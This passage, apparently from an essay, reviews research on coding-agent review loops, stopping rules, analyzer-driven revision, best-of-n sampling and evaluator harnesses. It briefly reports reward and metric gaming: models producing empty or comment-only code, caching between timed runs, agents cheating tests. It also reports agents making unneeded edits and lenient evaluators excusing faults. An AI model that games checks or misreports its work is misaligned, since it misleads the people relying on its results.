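The most informative feedback produced the best first revision and the largest loss afterwards. Across its 150 runs, the number of correct programs fell from 123 to 101 in the second round, while the number that had been correct at some point rose to 127 (84.7%). The second revision must therefore have repaired 4 of the 27 wrong programs and broken 26 of the 123 correct ones. At those rates, the threshold above which another revision does net harm is about 41%, and 82% of the programs were already correct.

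The other rows hardly change, so extra rounds don't always do harm. A sensible loop would also stop revising code once it passes its tests. When the loop didn't stop there, every extra round in McAndrews's experiments broke more programs than it fixed.

Gao and colleagues replayed their 900 runs to see what different stopping rules would have accepted:

| Stop when | Runs accepted | Accepted programs that were wrong | Runs accepted and correct |
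|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares that it is done | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| It does, and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| It does, and a further set of tests passes | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |

The visible tests removed most of the wrong acceptances. More runs ended with a correct program because the model kept working on code it would otherwise have submitted too early. The zero in the last row comes from only 30 functions, so Gao and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 9.5%.

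### Outdated failure reports

Test results apply only to the version of the code that was tested. Suppose a test shows that the to-do app lists tasks due today as overdue, and one agent fixes this by changing `<=` to `<`. If a second agent then receives the old report, it may conclude that the comparison is still wrong and change it again.

To measure this, Gao and colleagues took one correct version of each of 27 functions and gave the same code to the model with different kinds of evidence, five times each. The model could return the code unchanged. They couldn't simply compare the later rounds of their runs, because the feedback had already influenced which programs became correct.

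| Evidence supplied with the correct code | Broken by the 7B model, of 135 | Broken by the 14B model, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" or "fail" for this code | 0 | 4 |
| Detailed results for this code | 5 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as a report | 2 | 17 |
| Detailed failures from an earlier, wrong version | 12 | 34 |

The larger model broke 34 correct programs when shown outdated failures and 4 when shown current results, a statistically significant difference. It also broke 17 when shown neutral text, so the extra text alone may cause part of the damage. The difference between outdated failures and neutral text wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither were any of the smaller model's differences.

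One function encrypted text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places, 4 in the correct version and 12 in the wrong one. After reading the old failures, the 7B model changed the shift back to 12 in all five attempts. The failure report listed accurate inputs and expected outputs, but its description of the current code was false.

A harness can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the code and tests with each result. If the fingerprint doesn't match the current code, the harness reruns the tests before asking for a revision. This requires more test runs, which can be slow in a large project. Strict rules about fresh evidence can also reject a lot of good work. In another replay, a version counted as finished only if a 14-billion-parameter model approved it, the further tests passed, and the evidence behind it came from the version just before. This rule accepted no wrong programs,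 but it accepted only 38.4% of runs, compared with 76.9% without the freshness requirement.

### Keeping the last verified version

Even with current evidence, a revision can break something. A harness can limit the damage by saving the last version that passed its checks and replacing it only when a new version passes too. For any fault the checks can detect, this pushes b in the formula towards zero and the threshold towards 100%.

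Gao and colleagues tried this with the 7B model in 540 new runs, half starting from correct code and half from wrong code. The guarded harness also matched evidence to the current code and rejected any patch that failed the additional tests.

| Result | Ordinary harness | Guarded harness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken, of 135 | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong programs repaired, of 135 | 100 | 93 |
| Runs accepted and correct, of 270 | 219 | 211 |

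The guarded harness left more correct programs overall, 228 instead of 222, but it approved fewer of them as finished. The trial failed its preset standard because the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in correct, accepted runs. The apparent benefit could also be chance, since all 13 broken programs came from three functions.

Results from real projects were even less conclusive. Gao and colleagues tested similar guards on 24 bugs from nine Python projects with four models and found no statistically significant effects, but the agents finished too little work for an effect to show. In each set of 288 runs, the harness accepted between 4 and 12 results as complete, and most runs used up their 15 permitted actions. The clearest evidence of harm therefore comes from small models working on short functions. Stronger models will have different values of a and b,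 though Mao and colleagues' tests with false accusations show that these models can break correct work too.

If no test can decide between versions, a harness can let a reviewer vote. Wu and colleagues had a model judge each version eight times and replaced the saved version only if a new one gained at least five more votes. On the maths problems with altered copies, this left 74.2% of answers correct, compared with 11.6% after five forced revisions and 70.0% with no revision. On the ordinary problems, where revision usually helped, it left 81.0% correct, compared with 87.5% after five forced revisions. Their results suggest using this rule mainly when the reviewer is too unreliable to estimate q. (Drawing several fresh solutions instead of revising one avoids the problem of losing a good version, but something still has to choose among them.)

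Coding tools already save old versions, but not necessarily verified ones. Claude Code saves the files before each user prompt, and the user can restore them with `/rewind`. An overnight run that starts from one prompt may therefore have only one restore point, from before the work began. `/rewind` also doesn't undo changes made through shell commands or by most helper agents. The to-do app's loop has a better restore point because it commits to Git only after every test passes. If a later round of review breaks a test and the agent can't fix it, the harness can return to that commit.

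### Letting the agent leave the code alone

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model broke five programs after seeing current, detailed results, and all five came from one function. Each time, the model said it was done but returned no code, and the harness treated the reply as a failed patch. The researchers recommend three explicit answers: keep the code, patch it, or pass the problem to someone else. A harness that accepted "keep" would have saved all five programs.

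Newer agents also often edit code that needs no change. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed in the code. Across five models, the agents edited the program anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests, comments and documentation. Some edited it even after realising that the bug was gone. Any unnecessary edit can break working code, but the figures aren't estimates of b because these edits didn't necessarily break anything.

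The instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instruction also allowed them to do nothing. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest. "Review quality and fix" resembles the instruction that didn't allow the agents to do nothing, since it assumes that something needs fixing.

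Agents that are allowed to leave code unchanged need a good way to tell whether it needs work, because this permission also makes them more likely to skip necessary fixes. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave the agents 150 bugs with incomplete or incorrect fixes. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases with the bug report alone, and in 81.3% with the last instruction. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

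### Stopping rules in current tools

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on rounds. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, repeats a prompt until the agent writes an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or the loop reaches a maximum number of iterations. A limit keeps a loop from running forever, but the right number of rounds depends on q, a and b. In the first example, several more rounds would be worthwhile if 60 of the 100 programs were correct, but none would be if 96 were.

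A loop can instead stop when its progress slows. Agyekum and Santos suggest ending the repair of a cloud-configuration file when the share of security checks it passes rises by less than half a percentage point in each of two successive rounds. This rule adapts to each file, but it still counts a round that fixes two checks and breaks one as progress, so it works best when the loop also keeps a saved version of the file.

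A finish condition set with `/goal` ends the loop when the result meets it. In Claude Code, the model that checks the condition can also end the loop if it judges the condition impossible to meet. Because that model sees only the session record, Anthropic recommends conditions it can check from the agent's output, such as a test command that exits without an error. The user can add a limit to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns".

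OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* also recommends stating what must not get worse and when the agent should stop and report what is blocking it. Codex has to check the result against evidence such as test output before it marks a goal complete, and reaching the budget limit doesn't count as completion. The guide advises against using a goal when the condition for finishing is vague, as in "Make this better".

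The formula shows why such a request is a problem even for a capable agent. Wu and colleagues estimated a and b from up to 300 pairs of answers, written before and after a revision and each labelled right or wrong. Nobody can label such pairs for "review quality and fix" without deciding what counts as good. The finance team would see a check for duplicate payments in the import script as a repair, while the developer who runs the script once would see it as needless code. Until someone chooses between those standards, q, a and b have no values, and no harness can calculate when to stop.

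A test suite can measure how often a review breaks tested behaviour, which is one component of b, and a harness can undo those changes. But when the tests pass both before and after a review, they can't be used to estimate a, the chance that the review improved anything.

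## Turning quality into something that can be checked

Finding out whether a review improved anything requires choosing a check whose result can differ before and after the review. The check could be a number that a program computes from the code, or a list of written criteria that a separate model applies.

### Loops driven by a number

Static analyzers are a convenient source of numbers because they count suspect patterns without running the code. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write Python programs for 470 requests, many of them security-sensitive. Two analyzers then checked each program, Bandit for security flaws and Pylint for likely errors and style violations. The harness inserted the findings next to the lines they concerned, and GPT-4o rewrote the program.

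Each version got a score:

```
penalty = 30 × high-severity security findings
        + 20 × medium-severity security findings
        + 10 × low-severity security findings
        +  3 × Pylint findings

score = −penalty   if the program passes every test
      = −∞         if it fails any test
```

The harness kept a new version only if it scored at least as well as the old one, and stopped after ten rounds at most. With up to five findings per round, the results were:

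| Share of programs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A security finding | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| A style finding | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| A warning about reliability | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| All tests passed | 37.2% | 47.5% |

One of the paper's own examples shows why the tests belong in the score. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows of a database table and puts the table's name directly into the query. Bandit flagged this because an attacker who controls the name could insert commands. GPT-4o then used a placeholder for the name:

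```
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Placeholders are the standard defence, and Blyth and colleagues count the problem as resolved. But the database is SQLite, which accepts placeholders only for values, so this query always fails. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. The new version would fail a test that counts the rows of a real table, and be rejected. But if the program was already failing its tests, as most were at the start, the harness compares only the penalties and selects the version with the broken query.

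The system in *LLMLOOP* (2026) runs the analyzer PMD once the given tests pass or the attempts run out, which is about the point where the to-do app's harness asks for a review. PMD flags things like unused variables and empty error handlers, and the system prompts the model to fix them.

A loop can also use a number from a source other than an analyzer. GitHub Next's *Autoloop*, a research prototype, accepts any command that prints a number. The user specifies a goal, the files the agent may change and the command. On a schedule, the agent proposes a change, runs the command and keeps the change only if the number improves. It records what it has tried in text files that the user can read and edit.

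GitHub Next's example is a TypeScript version of pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. In one loop, an agent tries to speed up a sorting function. The score is the TypeScript function's running time divided by that of the pandas original, so a score below 1.0 means the TypeScript function is faster. The agent tries different families of sorting algorithm and keeps several variants so that it doesn't get stuck improving a poor one.

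The ratio shows clearly whether each change helped, but not which part of the function is slow. It also doesn't set a stopping point. A function that beats pandas could still get faster, so somebody has to decide when it is fast enough. Test coverage, another of GitHub Next's examples, does have a maximum of 100%. For ordinary features, Autoloop offers a test-driven mode in which each round adds one failing test based on a specification or a reference program and must not break any existing test.

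### Comparing a loop with several fresh attempts

Blyth and colleagues compared GPT-4o's first version with its version after up to ten more calls. Some of the improvement could have come just from more attempts. The usual way to check this is to compare against *best-of-n sampling*, which means generating n separate answers to the original request and keeping the best one by some rule.

Suppose a model writes four versions of the to-do app's `overdue` function, and the analyzer finds 9, 6, 8 and 3 problems in them. Keeping the last one cuts the count from an average of 6.5 to 3, although the model never saw a finding or revised anything. The same applies to correctness. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, then

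```
chance that at least one of n attempts is right = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of four is correct is about 94%. The harness still has to select the correct one, so the selection rule matters as much as the number of attempts.

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and found that they rarely gave the baseline the same number of model calls as the technique being tested. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. For 29% of the techniques tested, the studies reported no result for correctness.

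Kadam then tested ten techniques under equal limits of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task. The four main models were Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The techniques included an instruction to write good code, self-refinement (the model criticises and rewrites its own answer), a reviewer agent with a written rubric, and an analyzer loop based on Blyth and colleagues' method. Another technique, best-of-n, discarded answers that failed the example tests in the prompt, then kept the one with the lowest weighted count of analyzer findings.

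With a single call, the quality instruction raised the analyzers' count of maintainability issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines on all four models. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so issues per program rose even more. Measures that don't depend on the analyzers hardly changed.

That result is less surprising given that each maintainability task already stated a specific requirement, such as a naming style or a maximum length, so the instruction added only a general reminder. Orlanski and colleagues' prompt, which listed particular kinds of wasteful code to avoid, did produce cleaner code. Kadam's result suggests that telling a model that quality matters does little unless it is also told what to change.

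With up to four calls, Claude Opus 5.5 got these results:

| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity per function | Judge's score (1–5) | HumanEval+ problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.4 | 7.7 | 4.30 | 96.4% |
| Self-refinement | 20.5 | 7.5 | 4.31 | 89.5% |
| Reviewer agent | 17.8 | 7.0 | 4.47 | 95.8% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 7.3 | 4.73 | 98.1% |
| Analyzer loop | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.53 | 90.2% |

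This complexity score gives extra weight to branches inside other branches, which cyclomatic complexity does not. The judge in this table is Claude Opus 5.5 itself. HumanEval+ is the HumanEval problem set with many more tests.

The first column favours best-of-four because that method selects answers using closely related analyzer findings. Kadam therefore gives more weight to the complexity score, the judge's score and two security benchmarks that require programs to work and withstand attacks. Across these four measures and four models, self-refinement was significantly better than best-of-four in one of 16 comparisons and significantly worse in eight. The reviewer agent was better in three and worse in four.

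The reviewer agent's result is close to a tie with best-of-four. Two people who rated a sample of the programs found no significant difference between best-of-four and any other technique. The four-call limit allows self-refinement only one full round of criticism and rewriting, and the iterative techniques often stopped early, using about 60% of their calls on average. But neither iterative technique beat best-of-n on maintainability issues even with eight or 16 calls, so too few rounds probably isn't the whole explanation.

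By the analyzers' own counts, the analyzer loop's code had about half as many maintainability issues as best-of-four's. But the judge rated the loop's code lower than best-of-four's on all four models, and a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed on three of them. The loop's code still scored higher than a single attempt on three of the four models, so the loop may have helped a little, though picking one of four drafts helped more.

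The loop also solved fewer HumanEval+ problems than a single attempt did on three models, even though it rejected any revision that failed the example tests. That loss may be specific to HumanEval+, because the answers have probably leaked into the models' training data and a model that already solves 96% of the problems has little room to improve. On programming-contest problems published after the models' training ended, no technique differed significantly from a single attempt.

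Kadam's test on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks in real code repositories, is closer to what a coding agent does. Each "call" in this test was a complete agent run, and the feedback came between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a single run, 66.2% with analyzer findings between runs and 68.5% with self-criticism. Both drops were statistically significant. The results for the reviewer agent (76.6%) and best-of-four (71.9%) were not significantly different from the single run. The other three main models showed no significant differences, but they solved fewer than one task in five, so a review had few correct solutions to break.

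Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By point estimates, 51 improved their chosen measure over a single attempt. Only one did significantly better than best-of-n on its main measure, and 22 did significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons, so there is little reason to think that technique is better than best-of-n.

That comparison used short programs and a mid-sized open model, and its results may not carry over to an agent working on a large codebase. Best-of-n is also harder to use there, because writing a large program four times and discarding three versions would be very expensive. A harness could instead use it for single features, starting each attempt from the same existing code.

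### Goodhart's law

The analyzer loop illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. A low number of findings may well be a sign of care in code that people wrote without an analyzer in mind, but an agent working to reduce that number can do so without taking care.

For example, Pylint flags functions that have no description. An agent can add the line "Return the overdue tasks" above a function called `overdue`, which clears the flag but tells the reader nothing new. In Blyth and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o resolved 83% to 89% of the flags for missing descriptions.

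Kadam's review describes more serious cases. In one study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyzer CodeQL. In another, an effectively empty output got a perfect maintainability score. A model trained with a reward based only on quality measures learned to produce empty code or nothing but comments.

Best-of-n has the same weakness, because it also selects by the analyzers' counts. The more drafts it can choose from, the more strongly it favours whatever those counts reward. With Gemma 4 31B, the maintainability count kept falling as Kadam added drafts, but the share of programs that were both working and secure rose only at first:

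| Drafts to choose from | Working and secure programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% |
| 4 | 55.4% |
| 8 | 51.8% |
| 16 | 46.7% |

The fall from four drafts to 16 is larger than chance would explain. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the share was highest at 16 drafts (86.3%).

Reducing security warnings does not necessarily produce more programs that work and are secure. Of the 29 security techniques in the comparison of published techniques, 23 had fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only six of the 29 produced a larger share of working, secure programs. A detector can miss a vulnerability, and deleting a feature removes any warnings about it.

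Some metrics are harder to game because they closely measure what the user wants. Someone who wants faster sorting cares about the sorting time itself, whereas nobody wants a low Pylint count for its own sake. But even timing can be gamed. Kadam's review mentions programs that stored results between timed runs, so later runs had almost nothing to do. Tests can be gamed too, as Vaid's cheating agents showed.

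Kadam found that the better studies either accept a change only if the tests still pass or judge the final code with a measure that the loop never used. Few use both safeguards. A team could do the same with a review loop by letting the agent see one analyzer's findings and having a person read a few of the changes. If the number of findings keeps falling while the changes look pointless, the team should stop the loop.

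Kadam recommends using analyzer loops when removing warnings is itself the goal, such as when a company won't release code until certain warnings are gone. A loop can do most of the removal, but the company shouldn't take the result as evidence that the code is easier to maintain.

### Criteria instead of a count

Nobody has a good formula for deciding whether a web page looks original, or whether an error message makes sense to an accountant. For qualities like these, a harness can use an *evaluator*, a model instance that judges another instance's work. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of a harness built around an evaluator. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) names Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic Labs as the engineer behind it.

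Rajasekaran started with web page design. "Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, so Rajasekaran replaced it with four criteria and gave them to both the agent building the page and the evaluator:

| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole |
| Originality | Deliberate choices in place of templates and stock components |
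| Craft | Sound spacing, contrast and hierarchy of type |
| Functionality | Users can find the main actions and complete tasks |

Design quality and originality counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The originality criterion listed specific things to avoid, such as purple gradients over white cards, a common sign of AI-generated design. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores so that its grades would roughly match Rajasekaran's own.

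In each round, the evaluator opened the page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the four criteria and wrote a critique for the builder. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours. Scores usually rose for a while and then levelled off. The pages also tended to get more complicated. Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one, so a harness that kept only the newest version would have discarded the preferred one.

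Even before the evaluator had judged anything, first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria, presumably because the builder could read the criteria too. But the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria also made the pages look more alike, even though one criterion was originality.

### The contract before each sprint

Rajasekaran then extended the method to whole applications, with three agents called the planner, the generator and the evaluator. The generator worked in stages called *sprints* and took up one feature at a time. A run went like this:

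1. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It left out most technical detail, because a mistake there could spread through everything built later.
2. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The result was the *sprint contract*.
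3. The generator built what the contract described, checked its own work and handed it over.
4. The evaluator used the running app as a person would. It clicked through the pages, sent requests to the server, looked at what was in the database and checked each criterion in the contract.
5. It also scored the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each had a minimum score. If any score fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a report of what was wrong.

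The planner turned a one-sentence request for a tool to make simple video games into 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* reproduces some of the evaluator's findings for the tool. One criterion required that users be able to fill a rectangle by dragging the mouse. The evaluator found that dragging placed tiles only at the start and end points, and that nothing called the existing function for filling the rectangle. Another criterion required a way to reorder animation frames, but the server rejected such requests because it tried to parse "reorder" as a frame number.

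Both findings locate the fault more precisely than most failing tests do. A test of the rectangle tool would show which tiles were missing, but the evaluator also found the function that should have placed them, so the generator could go straight to the missing call.

The contract worked best where its criteria described behaviour. But one of the four graded areas was "code quality", which is almost as vague as the instruction to review quality and fix problems. The minimum score gives it a stopping point, but the meaning of a score depends on the evaluator's instructions and any examples it has seen.

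### Evaluators that are too kind

Agents were given a separate evaluator because they tended to approve their own work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst for design, where there is no test to check their judgment against.

A separate evaluator was lenient too at first. In early runs, it found real faults, then decided they weren't serious after all and approved the work. It also tried only the obvious actions, so it missed faults in less common situations. Jin and Chen's reviewers made the opposite error when they rejected large numbers of correct programs. Those reviewers had a short function and a written requirement to compare it with. An evaluator looking at a whole app has to decide how much each fault matters, which makes it easier to dismiss serious ones.

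Rajasekaran corrected the leniency by reading the evaluator's logs, finding decisions that seemed wrong and changing its instructions. After several rounds, the evaluator's grading seemed reasonable. Anthropic reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

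The account gives no rates of false acceptance or false rejection, so it's hard to tell how accurate the evaluator became. The tuning also made it agree with one person's judgment, which is sensible if the app is for that person or for users whose needs the person knows well. A different engineer reading the same logs might have corrected different decisions and ended up with a different evaluator.

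### What the evaluator was worth

Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* gives the time and cost of both versions of the game maker. The single agent took 20 minutes and $9, and produced the game that didn't respond to any key press. The full harness took six hours and $200. In its version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character sank into platforms and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

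The working game is better than the broken one, but this comparison has only one run of each version, and the runs differed in more than the evaluator. The harness also had a planner, a much longer specification and over 20 times the budget. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result. Kadam's experiments suggest that this would have compared well with the harness, at least for short programs, but nobody seems to have tried it here.

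Kadam's reviewer agent also had a rubric and a separate context, and it did about as well as best-of-four. I suspect that Anthropic's evaluator had two advantages over it, criteria written for the specific feature and the ability to use the app. If so, the contract and the browser may have helped more than the separation of builder and judge. To find out, someone would have to run the harness with a general rubric in place of the contract, and again with an evaluator that only reads the code.

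The evaluator also became less useful when the model improved. Rajasekaran built the first version with Claude Opus 4.5, whose work often had serious faults that the evaluator could catch. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more of the work correctly without help, so the evaluator added only cost there, though it still helped with the hardest parts.

With Opus 4.6, the harness built a music-production program in about four hours for $124. Some of the features the generator built did little more than appear on the screen. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less help with the music, because Claude can't hear.

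Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that any harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date. Both of Rajasekaran's models are now several versions old. A team that builds such a harness should probably remove the evaluator occasionally to see whether the result gets worse.

### What each method supplies

Numbers and written criteria can both serve as concrete targets, but they do so in different ways:

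| | A measured number | Written criteria and an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the present code | Usually repeatable, but it may not reflect the real goal | Can address the real goal directly, but depends on the evaluator's judgement |
| What is missing | An analyzer gives a rule and a line; a running time gives neither | The criterion that failed, often with the cause |
| When to stop | When the number reaches a limit, if someone has set one | When every criterion holds and every score is high enough |
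| How it goes wrong | The number improves and the code doesn't | The evaluator excuses faults or misses them |

The two methods work well together, because many criteria can become tests once someone has written them down. For the payment-import script that runs every night for the finance team, a contract might have three criteria:

1. Importing the same file twice leaves one copy of each payment in the database.
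2. A file with a malformed row changes nothing in the database.
3. The error message gives the row number and makes it clear to someone in finance what to correct.

Ordinary tests can check the first two criteria and the row number in the third. Only the clarity of the message needs an evaluator or an accountant to judge it. A review against this contract has a definite end, and it gives the agent no reason to rename variables or add support for Excel files.

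None of these criteria came from the code. Somebody who knew how the finance team uses the script had to choose them.

Numeric scores also depend on choices of this kind. In Blyth and colleagues' score, ten style complaints count as much as one serious security flaw. The researchers set the weights by expert consensus and call them preliminary. A bank would probably want a bigger difference between the two weights, and a developer with a throwaway script might set every weight to zero.

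The agents in Anthropic's harness negotiated each contract themselves, but Rajasekaran had defined quality for them by writing the criteria, giving originality extra weight, supplying the scored examples and correcting the evaluator's decisions. Rajasekaran had also told the planner to look for places to add AI features, so a simple game maker ended up with an AI level designer. Where the instructions left something open, the planner guessed, and the evaluator then held the generator to those guesses. InfoQ notes that a team using such a harness has to set the criteria and calibrate the scoring itself.

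## Where knowledge of what a codebase needs comes from

An agent that reviews code overnight can get its criteria from files, from people, from records of how the program has behaved, or from its own guesses.

### OpenAI's golden principles

*Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the fullest account of written rules. It describes how a team at OpenAI, first three engineers and later seven, built a product by having Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. They started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, it held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Agents did almost all the reviewing, and each change went through a review loop until every reviewing agent approved it.

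Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, so the bad ones spread. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". This took too much time to continue as the codebase grew, so they put a set of "golden principles" into the repository. Lopopolo gives two examples of these opinionated, mechanical rules:

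- Use shared utility packages instead of writing a new helper function each time.
- Don't guess the structure of data that comes from outside. Check it on arrival, or use a library that guarantees its types.

On a regular schedule, background agents look for code that departs from the principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and open small pull requests with fixes. An engineer can review most of these pull requests in under a minute.

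The first principle would settle whether to merge the to-do app's two date comparisons, which the tests couldn't do. Beck calls duplication a hint, but the OpenAI team made removing it a rule for its own codebase. A reviewing agent can then look for copies and stop when none remain, but it will sometimes merge code that should have stayed separate.

Programs enforce some of the team's other rules. Each business area has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Custom static analyzers reject code that breaks this rule, and their error messages include instructions for fixing it. An agent that breaks the rule therefore gets a clear failure and guidance on how to fix it, much as it would from a good failing test.

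The team keeps adding to its rules by documenting what it learns from review comments, refactoring and bugs users run into. When documentation isn't enough, the team turns the rule into a check. Anything that stays in a chat thread or somebody's head "effectively doesn't exist" for the agent, as Lopopolo puts it.

In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a response on Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that all these measures serve the code's internal quality and finds no explanation of how the team verifies what the product does. A program could follow both golden principles and still import every payment twice. Lopopolo mentions that Codex reproduces bugs in a browser and records videos of the fixes, but gives no figures for how often the product fails or how often the automatic clean-up breaks something. Böckeler also notes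 that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

### Context files

The OpenAI team first tried to put everything into one large AGENTS.md, a context file of plain-text instructions that an agent loads at the start of each session (Claude Code's version is CLAUDE.md). The file left less room for the task itself, gave too many rules equal importance and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of more detailed documents, and an agent now regularly looks for outdated ones.

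Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects for *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* and found context files in 26.3% of them. Nearly all the files contained rules, but 74.0% of the instructions gave no reason, and only 10.8% of the projects cited an incident or other evidence. A reason helps a reviewer judge how far a rule extends. An agent told to "keep every bank file" could never delete one from the finance team's folder, but if it were told to "keep bank files for seven years, because the auditors may ask for them", it could delete the older ones.

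Context files also tend to cover how to build a program more thoroughly than what the program needs. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 2,300 context files in which only 14.5% specified anything about security, and the same share specified anything about performance. The files also rarely describe how developers expect the system to change, according to earlier research cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026).

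Experiments on whether context files help have had mostly disappointing results. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller ones. The table shows how the results changed when they added a context file:

| Context file | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
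| Written by a model, smaller projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, smaller projects | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. Repository overviews didn't help agents find the right files sooner. Specific instructions did affect agents' behavior. For example, agents used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend writing down only what the repository doesn't already contain, such as unusual conventions.

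In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times and found no measurable effect on correctness either, though with only 17 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The agents usually failed because they built something badly, not because they lacked a fact about the project. A warning in one context file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes may have saved time. With that file, Claude ran the suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though on just five tasks. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports a broader saving, with median completion time down 28.6%, so the evidence on cost is mixed.

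These experiments measured correctness, time and cost, so they are weak evidence about reviews. For example, a note that auditors need old bank files won't help an agent fix a bug, but it matters a lot when an agent is deciding whether to delete those files.

Agents also don't follow all the rules they are given. Voria and colleagues wrote scripts to check 2,053 instructions against agents' commits in real projects. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Average compliance was 38.2% for instructions about architecture, compared with 59.8% overall. These figures are rough, because a typical instruction applied to only three commits and about three in ten scripts didn't check their instruction correctly.

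Ghimire and Damian's results suggest one reason why architecture is difficult. They checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which, and found that the code already broke 33 of them on the day someone wrote them down. Nearly all of those stayed broken. Such a rule describes the architecture the team wants, but the agent sees a different architecture in the code. If other agents copy existing patterns as Codex did at OpenAI, they may well follow the code rather than the rule. A broken rule is still useful for a review, because it identifies a specific difference between what the team has and what it wants.

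### Asking questions

A context file can only answer questions that somebody anticipated, but an agent can also ask new ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured the benefit on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request, questions a client, and then builds the software without further contact. Another model plays the client and has the full requirements. The table shows how many tasks passed every acceptance test:

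| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The strongest of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% after asking. The scores in the first row are probably so low partly because the missing requirements included details that the tests depend on and an agent is unlikely to guess, such as how to start the program and what format its output should take. A real client would probably be less helpful than the simulated one, which was always available and had its answers checked by another model.

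Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

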